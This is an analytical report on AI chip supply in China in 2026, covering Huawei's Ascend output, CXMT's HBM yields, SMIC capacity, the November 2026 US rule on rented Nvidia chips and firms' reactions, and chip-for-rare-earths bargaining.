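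Huawei responded by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It probably uses a version of the cheaper, slower memory found in phones, which China's biggest memory maker, CXMT, already produces in volume. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, where slower memory matters least. Epoch AI expects half of all Ascends made in 2026 to be 950PRs.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
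|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Foreign memory accounts for about 43 percent of the computing power in this estimate. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smugglers and Chinese memory makers.

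### CXMT's first advanced HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory, but it has only just begun to make advanced HBM. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said in October that only 20 to 30 percent of the company's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. HBM3E is the type of HBM in Nvidia's H200. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

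Stacking magnifies the effect of small faults on yield. If one bad layer ruins an eight-layer stack, a 70 percent yield requires each layer to succeed about 96 percent of the time. At 84 percent per layer, the yield falls to 25 percent. CXMT may therefore be closer to SK Hynix in the quality of each step than in yield, but for now it needs nearly three times as many wafers for each usable stack.

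A company would normally wait for better yields before selling. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision not to wait to China's memory shortage and to limits on imported equipment. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. By September, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller chip companies had raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent.

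The report also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. The 950DT needs memory of at least HBM3 class, and chips are finished about five months after the factory starts making the memory wafers. Unless CXMT was already making plenty of HBM3, it probably could not have supplied enough for that many chips by December. Without those chips, Huawei's total would be about 760,000 H100e.

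CXMT's HBM output should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that the company will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

American export controls on chipmaking equipment slow this growth but have gaps. To connect the layers of a stack, a factory etches tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. According to Epoch AI, Washington controls the tools that fill the holes and the etching tools made by Lam Research, an American company, but not those made by its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. It also doesn't control the machines that align and bond the layers. The controls are tighter for processors, because SMIC can't buy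 the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade, with about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC.

### Is SMIC the real limit?

Some analysts think processors are the tighter constraint. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that China is limited more immediately by SMIC's advanced manufacturing capacity than by its own ability to design chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices.

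But those figures cover all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. Its record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion is just as ambiguous. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that demand for AI-related chips exceeded the company's expectations, but the examples are power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers. These parts surround an AI processor in a server, so demand for them is little evidence of how many Ascend dies SMIC can make.

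Both views can also be right about different companies. Huawei probably gets most of the wafers it needs but runs short of HBM, while a smaller designer may not get enough wafers. SMIC's output could still limit how many 950PRs Huawei can make, since that chip needs no HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts are upper limits if processors or packaging run out before memory does.

A less noticed part of the November 2026 rule is likely to increase competition for SMIC's wafers. TSMC could still make some advanced chips for Chinese designers, though not for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and it originally gave them three ways to do so. Morrison Foerster explains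 that the new rule narrows those options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A factory can no longer simply accept the customer's description of the chip, according to Morales (2026) in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

TSMC reacted to the rule within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company will halt some orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the Chinese customer gets an American licence. Most designers will have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging, and can't make a competitive AI chip that way. They can try to move their designs to SMIC, but that takes time and lengthens SMIC's queue. So the rule that makes American chips harder to rent also reduces the supply of Chinese-designed ones.

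### Under 4 percent of Nvidia, and 90 percent of China

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total, equal to 880,000 H100s, would be less than 4 percent of that. The uncertainty range is wide, but its upper end is only 6 percent. Yet in August, TrendForce (2026) forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market that year.

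The two forecasts are compatible because the Chinese market is small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales. TrendForce reports that the investment bank Bernstein expected Huawei to have more than half of the Chinese market in 2026. If Huawei's 880,000 H100e were exactly half, the whole market would be 1.76 million, less than 8 percent of Nvidia's output. Chinese companies could supply 90 percent of their home market and still make few chips by world standards.

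The domestic share can also rise because imports fall. China bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which Nvidia and AMD supplied 2.36 million, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The other 1.64 million, or 41 percent, were domestic. If foreign sales fell to 180,000 and Chinese makers produced no more chips than in 2025, their share would rise to 90 percent of a market less than half as large.

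Chinese chipmakers are increasing production, and TrendForce expects shipments of high-end domestic chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. Applied to the 2025 figure of 1.64 million, that growth gives about 3 million chips. If those made up 90 percent of the market, Chinese firms would buy about 3.3 million chips in total, still fewer than in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures include weaker chips that TrendForce may leave out. This difference probably also explains why IDC still put Nvidia's market share at 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

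All these market shares leave out rented chips. Tencent's lease with Oracle alone may provide more than a quarter as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. Domestic chips could therefore make up 90 percent of the Chinese market while Chinese firms still depended heavily on American ones.

### What forecasters got wrong about imports

The 90 percent forecast was a large revision. In December 2025, just after President Trump approved the H200, TrendForce (2025) expected domestic chips to have about 50 percent of the high-end market in 2026 and imports such as the H200 nearly 30 percent. One forecast from early 2026 gave imports a larger role, with legally imported H200s providing about 60 percent of the computing power China would acquire that year and Huawei's Ascends about 25 percent. Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad would supply the rest.

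That forecast implied imports of roughly 440,000 H200s. About 600,000 reached Hong Kong, but by early November only a few tens of thousands were known to have reached buyers. The forecast's estimate of American supply was reasonable, but its assumption that Beijing would let the chips in was wrong.

Forecasts of this kind usually simulate each source of chips separately and report the median for each. These medians may not add up to the median for the total. Suppose legal imports are equally likely to be 0, 100,000 or 500,000 chips, and smuggling is equally likely to be 50,000, 100,000 or 300,000. Each has a median of 100,000, but the median of the nine possible totals is 300,000, more than the 200,000 you get by adding the two medians. This is because each quantity can exceed its median by more than it can fall below it. Averages do add up, to 350,000 in this example. Legal imports are especially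 hard to describe with one number, since a single decision in Beijing can change them from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands.

### After the stockpile

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, eight times the 120,000 that Chinese HBM supports in the 2026 estimate. That would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's output would also grow, to nearly 100 million H100e.

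The 1 percent is also a low estimate of what Huawei could produce without foreign memory, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory. In 2026 those chips add three times as much computing power as the chips with Chinese HBM, and the two groups together equal about 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's published plans after 2026 don't include another chip with such slow memory, but that could change if HBM stays scarce.

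The outlook is somewhat better for inference. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

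Better designs will raise the computing power Huawei gets from each HBM stack. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But an earlier launch won't increase the supply of memory, and CXMT's HBM production will still be small then.

By 2030, Huawei could be making 12 to 18 million H100e a year, according to a rough calculation by Epoch AI. This assumes an optimistic scenario in which China's memory makers raise their HBM capacity eighteenfold from the end of 2026. That output would be at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than four times all the computing power that ChinaTalk found Chinese firms using in April 2026, including rentals. The comparison with Nvidia matters for who leads in AI, but American leverage depends more on whether Chinese firms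 can meet their own needs. They could do that while Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

### Whether American chips take Huawei's customers

The dispute between Sacks and McGuire depended largely on whether Huawei can sell every chip it makes. In 2026 it probably can. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, based on existing orders for the 950PR. At the reported price of about $16,000 per 950PR card, $12 billion would buy 750,000 cards, the number Huawei reportedly planned to ship. Big customers probably pay less, so the exact match is partly luck, but the orders are clearly large.

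The price increases also suggest that chips are in short supply. Expensive memory explains part of the increases, but a company with unsold stock would find it hard to charge up to 50 percent more. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies in spring 2026, concludes that a lack of computing power is holding those companies back.

Huawei gets some of its orders only because of Beijing's pressure. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, some firms would surely cancel their Ascend orders, but other buyers would replace them, at least while chips are this scarce. State projects are one reliable source of demand, since Beijing plans to spend about 2 trillion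 yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with at least 80 percent of the core technology coming from domestic companies.

Renting American chips displaces even fewer Huawei sales than importing them does. Chinese firms use rented Blackwells mainly to train models, while half the chips Huawei makes in 2026 are designed for prefill. A ban on rentals would increase demand for Ascends, but CXMT would take at least a year to make more of the HBM they use. For now, nearly every American chip that a Chinese firm buys or rents adds to China's computing power, as McGuire argued.

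Nvidia's cheaper cards are the most likely exception. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950PR to the RTX Pro 6000, an Nvidia workstation card with similar speed and bandwidth. The RTX PRO 5500, which Chinese firms have ordered by the million, belongs to the same family. Since the 950PR doesn't need HBM, Huawei could probably make more of them if it had the orders and SMIC could supply the wafers. These weaker Nvidia cards may therefore hold Huawei back more than the H200 or rented Blackwells.

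American chips could begin to take many more sales from Huawei around 2028, when CXMT should be making HBM in large quantities and Huawei may have to look for buyers for its chips. This could happen sooner if demand for AI slowed, or later if CXMT's yields stayed low. Sacks' argument for selling American chips to China would then be stronger, but Washington would have less leverage from threatening to withhold them, because Chinese firms would have more domestic chips to use instead.

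## How firms reacted when Washington restricted rentals in November 2026

The November 2026 rule was the first real test of how well Chinese firms can manage without rented American chips. Within two weeks of the rule taking effect, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their planned Nvidia spending to domestic chips. But they could not be sure of getting enough domestic chips, and people close to the companies expected Chinese cloud providers to invest less in AI overall. Outside China, the owners of chips meant for Chinese tenants began looking for other customers.

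### What the rule requires

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. Under the new rule, a Chinese engineer who logs in to a server in Malaysia still isn't exporting anything, but the companies that supply the server's chips now need a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP.

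As under the rules on sales, a company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, so ByteDance can't avoid the restrictions by renting through its Singaporean subsidiary. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across data centres networked to share work and data as a single system. An owner therefore can't stay below it by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. An owner that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks also needs a licence if it later offers them to Tencent.

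A separate rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, though the exporter has to report the shipment. The exemption appears to apply only to this rule, so Oracle could fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to give Tencent more than 12 million TPP there.

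Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An owner that ignored the deadline would keep its chips but might never be able to buy another from Nvidia, which is a serious threat to a company that has to replace its chips every few years. BIS makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so some owners may challenge the agency. The rule's exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people, would matter most to ByteDance.

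The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese firms can still rent Nvidia chips there if they can find willing owners.

### How low the limit is

The limit equals about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts it at about 330 B200s. A B300 has roughly 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, so about 200 B300s, or 25 eight-chip servers, would reach the limit.

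All the leases with a published number of chips are far above the limit.

| Tenant and owner | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, from Oracle | about 100,000, type not public | 130 if H200s, 300 if B200s |
| ByteDance, from Aolani | about 36,000 B200s | 110 |
| Tencent, from Datasection | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| ByteDance, from Nscale | 2,304 B200s | 7 |
| INF Tech, owner not public | about 2,300 Blackwells | 7 if B200s |

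Tencent's chips from Oracle are in several data centres, which BIS might count separately if they aren't linked. But even if Oracle had spread them evenly over ten sites, each site would be at least 13 times over the limit.

A cluster just below the limit is of little use for training a leading model. DeepSeek would have needed about 2.7 times as long to train V3 on 760 chips as on the 2,048 it used, and developers have since moved to much larger models. The limit affects inference less. DeepSeek's own service handles an estimated 64 users per chip. At that rate, 330 B200s could serve about 21,000 people at once, or somewhat fewer after setting aside chips for prefill.

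A Chinese company could in principle serve many more foreign users by renting small clusters from unconnected owners in Europe or Japan. BIS might treat those sites as linked if the company balanced its users' requests among them. Morrison Foerster expects the way BIS adds up sites to be a main subject of the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

### Warnings before the rule

The November rule comes fairly close to what economists call a natural experiment, a sudden change that is especially informative because its timing has nothing to do with the behaviour they want to study. Washington had discussed restricting rentals for years, but it acted when it did largely because of the scandal over the neocloud Megaspeed. American authorities reportedly considered a former Megaspeed executive with ties to Jensen Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset, which China has denied.

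The scandal strengthened one side of a dispute within the administration. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department had stood in the way. BIS (2026) announced in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. McGuire called this unprecedented and inferred that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule. No sudden change in Chinese demand for chips explains the rule's timing, so a later change in firms' behaviour more likely resulted from the rule.

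The comparison is less clean because firms had warnings. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give the Commerce Department direct authority over remote access to restricted technology, whereas the November rule can limit that access only through the supply of chips. BIS's May reminder about sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not cover rentals, but it showed firms that the agency was looking at their business abroad.

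By 12 November Chinese firms were trying to reserve more chips overseas because they feared that the scandal would help the bill pass the Senate. AsiaOne's sources said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity and that other companies had approached data-centre operators. Smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. In China's grey market, traders had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips.

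In the earlier model, a higher risk of a cut-off makes a firm more willing to switch away from American chips, but these firms tried to rent more of them. They may have expected Washington to exempt existing contracts, just as a sales ban doesn't affect chips already delivered. They also couldn't have found enough domestic chips within weeks. The rush therefore suggests strong demand for American chips, although the few, unnamed sources described talks more than signed leases.

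Nvidia had already set its own limit early in November, telling its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the limit as a revenue threshold and quotes the reaction that it "will definitely hurt business". Other accounts describe a cap on the share of chips rented to Chinese firms.

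By either measure, the limit would have been a problem for some of the best-known owners. ByteDance's subsidiary supplied about 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and Aolani reportedly agreed to provide ByteDance with 36,000 B200s, about 75 percent of the 48,000 chips Aolani expects to have in early 2027. Nvidia probably hoped that a moderate limit would head off a stricter one from Washington, but Washington imposed a stricter one within two weeks.

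### What sellers and owners did

The companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report in which two people said the sellers had told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese companies.

Suppose a neocloud in Japan owns 10,000 B200s. Under Nvidia's limit, it could have rented about 4,900 of them to Chinese firms. Under the rule, it can rent those firms about 330 without a licence. If it wants to buy more chips from these sellers, it can't rent any to Chinese firms.

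The sellers' caution makes sense because the rule depends on what a seller knows about the use of the chips, and a neocloud with a few Chinese tenants today may have many next year. Checking every customer's tenants costs money, and a seller that makes a mistake could lose its business with Nvidia. Sellers have many other buyers waiting, so refusing is cheaper. Washington can therefore restrict rentals more tightly than its rule requires, and with few officials, but it loses some control over the details. If BIS later wanted to reward Beijing by granting licences, it would have to persuade sellers and owners that serving Chinese tenants was safe again.

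Nvidia also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four that the rule names. Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule, according to a Financial Times report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Malaysia had reasons not to resist, even though data centres for foreign tenants bring it a lot of investment. American cloud companies are among the biggest investors, and Malaysia needs American licences for any other chips it wants.

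Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites three people who told CNBC that an unusual number of chips were for sale. Two of them said the chips were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had named the rule as its reason for selling.

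The number of chips sold is small compared with what Chinese firms already rent. Even 10,000 B300s would equal only about 25,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.4 percent of ChinaTalk's central estimate of Chinese rentals. The sales show that some owners have given up on future Chinese business, but not that existing tenants have lost their chips. No owner is yet known to have closed a large Chinese account because of the rule.

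### Rents fell abroad while prices rose in China

The hourly rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing power. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to buyers in the United States. He declined to name the neoclouds.

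It isn't certain that the rule caused the whole drop. The October index figure predates the rule by more than two weeks, and Nvidia's limit on Chinese tenants came in between. The drop was also small compared with the earlier rise. A year earlier, a B300 had rented for $4.55, so the November price was still 58 percent higher. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which doesn't suggest a glut.

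A bigger effect could come in February. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent about 11 percent of the chips available for rent worldwide. If they gave up all of these chips at once, other customers would have about 13 percent more to rent. Chinese firms were probably still renting most of them in November.

The chips' owners also have less reason to fight the rule because rents are high elsewhere. Adjusted for the chips' speed, the November market price for a B300 was about 1.8 times what Tencent pays Oracle if Tencent's chips are H200s, and 4.5 times if they are B200s. A five-year contract with a large advance payment is bound to be cheaper than a short rental, and Oracle might have to return some of Tencent's money. Still, an owner that loses a Chinese customer can probably find another, perhaps at a better price. Nvidia is in a similar position. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive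 at the time, said she expected strong results despite the rule because demand for the company's chips far exceeded supply.

Chip owners were expected to be among the groups that wanted to keep Chinese customers, which would have made a cut-off costly for the American side too. The chip shortage has removed much of that cost for now, so Washington's threat to end rentals is more believable in 2026 than it would be if data centres were half empty.

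Inside China, by contrast, B300 prices seem to have risen. Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million in early November. By 25 November, a B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million. If both prices are for the usual eight chips, the price per chip rose from $350,000 to as much as $425,000.

A year's rent for one B300 abroad fell from about $68,000 to $63,000 over roughly the same period. A smuggled chip therefore cost as much as 5.2 years of rent before the rule and 6.7 years afterwards. One would expect this if Chinese firms had lost a good substitute for smuggled chips and other customers could now rent the chips those firms had been using. The calculation uses the highest price quoted in Shenzhen, and the two black-market prices come from different sellers, so only the direction of the change is reasonably reliable. Traders had also begun stockpiling before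 the rule, which alone would have raised prices.

### Delays at the smaller developers

Chinese AI start-ups reported trouble almost immediately. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It now aims for the end of the year, but Cornelißen cites reports that the restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot warned that losing all its overseas chips could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, would arrive in mid-2027.

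The rule can't have caused much of Zhipu's first delay. A model due in November should have been nearly finished by the 19th, when the rule took effect, and existing customers can keep their rented chips for at least 90 days. Nvidia's earlier limit may have had some effect. Cornelißen also blames American developers' measures against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's output. The possible delay into 2027 is easier to attribute to the rule, because post-training and testing also need a lot of computing power.

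Zhipu trained its image model entirely on Huawei's chips. If it could have trained its flagship model the same way at short notice, losing rented chips should not have threatened the model's schedule.

Moonshot's warning that the time between its models could grow from six months to a year or longer allows a rough estimate of how much it depends on foreign data centres. If all six months were training time, doubling it would mean that overseas chips made up half of the company's training capacity. But some of the six months must go to research and testing that extra chips would not shorten. If four months were training, they would stretch to ten, which would put the overseas share at 60 percent. Both estimates would be higher if the gap between models grew to more than a year.

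Moonshot has reasons to give a pessimistic estimate. Investors will forgive a late model more easily if Washington is to blame, and the company may hope that Beijing will let it import some of the H200s in Hong Kong. But the estimate fits The Information's reporting that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

### The large companies' budgets

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were revising their 2027 spending plans by early December, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report citing four people. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to domestic suppliers, and would move most of that budget if it lost all access to Nvidia's chips. None of the three had decided how much to shift, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce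 the rule.

One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. Half of that, $2.25 billion, would buy 107,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs at about $21,000 each, with a combined peak speed of about 82,000 H100e. At the $46,000 that Nscale paid per B200, the same money would buy B200s with a combined peak speed of about 122,000 H100e. If Tencent spent half its budget on Ascends, it would get about a third less computing power for that money than it had planned, and the loss would be larger in practice if the Ascends ran less efficiently.

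Tencent would also have to find the chips. Those 82,000 H100e equal 9 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Alibaba and ByteDance shifted similar amounts, the three companies together would need 28 percent of that output on top of what they already buy. Alibaba plans to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, so the combined share could be higher.

Each company is also turning to chips in which it has a stake. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design. This makes them less dependent on Huawei, which will have many other customers to supply. But TSMC and Samsung are now harder to use, so the companies' chip designers may all have to wait for manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

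The companies' plans for total spending show their dependence on American chips more clearly than their shift to domestic chips does. Three of the sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If domestic chips were an adequate replacement that merely cost more, the companies would have to spend more to get the same computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the day before the rule took effect that it "sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

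The companies may have other reasons to spend less. Tencent's AI investments had already made its cash flow negative, and any firm might delay spending until the rules are clear. Executives also have a reason to complain while BIS is accepting comments on the rule. But they also have a reason to tell Beijing that they can manage with domestic chips, so public pessimism from two of China's biggest technology companies carries some weight.

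### What would show dependence or substitution

Part of the shift to domestic chips would have happened without the rule. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* cites a Bloomberg survey in which Chinese executives already expected domestic products to rise from 30 to 46 percent of their AI chip spending within a year. Only a rise beyond that expectation is evidence of a reaction to the rule. If a company with a 46 percent domestic share then moved half of its remaining foreign spending to domestic chips, the share would reach 73 percent. A share of 50 percent by late 2027 would hardly differ from the earlier trend.

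The rule's effects are hard to separate from those of other events in the same weeks. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China two days before the rule took effect, so companies were losing a way to buy American chips as well as a way to rent them. A firm that orders more Ascends for inference in December may be replacing H200s or RTX cards it expected to import.

In judging whether domestic chips have replaced rented ones, the total amount of computing power matters more than domestic chips' share of it. That share would rise to 100 percent if every American chip disappeared, even if Chinese factories did not increase production. Substitution would mean that companies received enough additional domestic chips to keep their total computing power growing and released their next models roughly on schedule. The most convincing single case would be if Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek lost its rented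 chips and then trained a flagship model on domestic ones, and the model performed about as well as its foreign rivals.

Late or weaker models would point to dependence on rented chips, especially if developers with many chips in China kept to their schedules while those that had relied on rentals fell behind. A move to data centres in the United States would also point to dependence, because Chinese firms have mostly avoided them and a company that went there now would be accepting more surveillance and political risk to keep its Nvidia chips. An application for a licence under the new rule would be another sign of how badly a Chinese tenant needed the chips, since the tenant would be letting their owner report its identity and its use of the chips to BIS. No such move or application is publicly known so far.

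Beijing's reaction could be the most informative. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about 58 percent of the combined peak speed of all the chips ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms were renting. If the government lets many of them in after February, it will have concluded that domestic chips can't fill the gap soon enough. If it keeps them out while developers lose their rentals, it is either confident in domestic chips or willing to accept slower progress in AI to support its chip industry. The release dates of the next Chinese models would help show which explanation is right.

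The first models trained wholly under the new conditions will probably not arrive before the middle of 2027. Tenants may keep their current chips until at least 17 February, and models released in the next few months will have been trained mostly on chips rented before the rule. Even with spare capacity, a factory needs about five months to turn a new memory order into finished AI chips.

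## What chip access has won in negotiations, and what earlier export bans did

Since April 2025, Washington has repeatedly tightened and loosened its chip rules during a trade war with Beijing. Its clearest gain in return has been partial access to Chinese rare earths, which American companies could buy without special permission before the trade war. Earlier export bans show the longer-term effects of such bargaining, because the buyers have had years to find substitutes.

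### Chips for rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and many other products. China produced more than 91 percent of the world's refined rare earths in 2024, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025).

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
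| April 2025 | raises tariffs and requires licences for the H20 | requires licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| June–July 2025 | lifts curbs on chip design software, then lets Nvidia sell the H20 again | approves more magnet exports |
| September–October 2025 | extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies | announces much wider rare earth controls |
| 30 October 2025 | agrees to suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year | agrees to suspend the wider controls for a year |
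| December 2025–January 2026 | offers the H200 | lets in almost none until the summer |
| June 2026 | adds Chinese companies to a Pentagon blacklist | restricts exports to 10 American companies |
| September 2026 | extends the truce to 10 January 2027 | extends the truce to 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | restricts rentals | threatens countermeasures |

The H20 is the chip concession most likely to have won something in return. In July 2025 Lutnick said Washington had included it in the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used it in bargaining. But a month earlier, Bessent had denied any exchange of chips for rare earths.

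The timing also counts against the claim that Beijing released rare earths to get the H20. China's magnet exports more than doubled in June from their low in May, before Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the chip. After talks in London that month, Washington lifted newer curbs on other goods, including chip design software, which Chinese designers had no quick way to replace. Two weeks after the H20 decision, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the chip's security. Beijing would hardly have discouraged companies from buying the H20 so soon if it had released rare earths to get it. It may have cared more about getting Washington to relax a control than about the chip.

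The exchange that autumn was larger, but AI chips were a small part of it. On 29 September Washington extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to the subsidiaries they controlled. Ten days later Beijing announced controls on rare earths and on many foreign products that contain them. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and on 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed to the truce.

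Tan thinks Washington's power over export licences helped it keep access to rare earths. That is a fair view, but the subsidiaries rule covered far more than chips, and Washington also lowered some tariffs. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell chips. In effect, Washington gave up a month-old rule to reverse the rare earth controls that the rule had helped provoke, leaving both sides roughly where they had been in early September.

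### What the H200 offer bought

Trump announced H200 sales after that meeting, and the formal easing in January followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, as Reuters reports. Neither government has publicly linked a Chinese concession to the offer. By the May 2026 summit, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was still letting in almost none of the chips. Because Beijing didn't want its companies to import them, Washington could hardly expect much in return.

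Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but the meetings achieved little. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, by November China was on track to buy the soybeans it had pledged for the year, but only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China had not freed two detained Americans whose release Washington was seeking. The May summit had produced a framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and in November the two sides agreed to map out a plan for it but gave no timetable.

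Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that Washington had gained nothing strategically, while Beijing had won an easing of the technology embargo. This is somewhat too harsh, since the truce has held and Beijing has not restored the controls it suspended in October 2025. Nobody can know whether Beijing would have restored them if Washington had refused to sell any chips. But the truce began before the H200 offer, and tariffs and soybeans would have given both sides reason to keep it even without chip sales.

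Beijing also fulfils its promises slowly on purpose, according to Shen Weizhong, a former Foreign Ministry official now at a Beijing think tank. The Chinese have learned that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", he said. If Washington becomes tougher, Beijing can withhold the rest of what it promised without announcing a new restriction.

### Why rare earths work faster than chips

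In May 2025 Ford closed a factory in Chicago for about a week because it was short of magnets. Carmakers keep small stocks, so a halt in shipments can stop production within weeks. A ban on chip sales takes longer to do harm, because buyers keep the chips they have. In a dispute that both leaders want to settle within a month or two, the faster threat gives more leverage, even if the slower one would eventually do greater damage.

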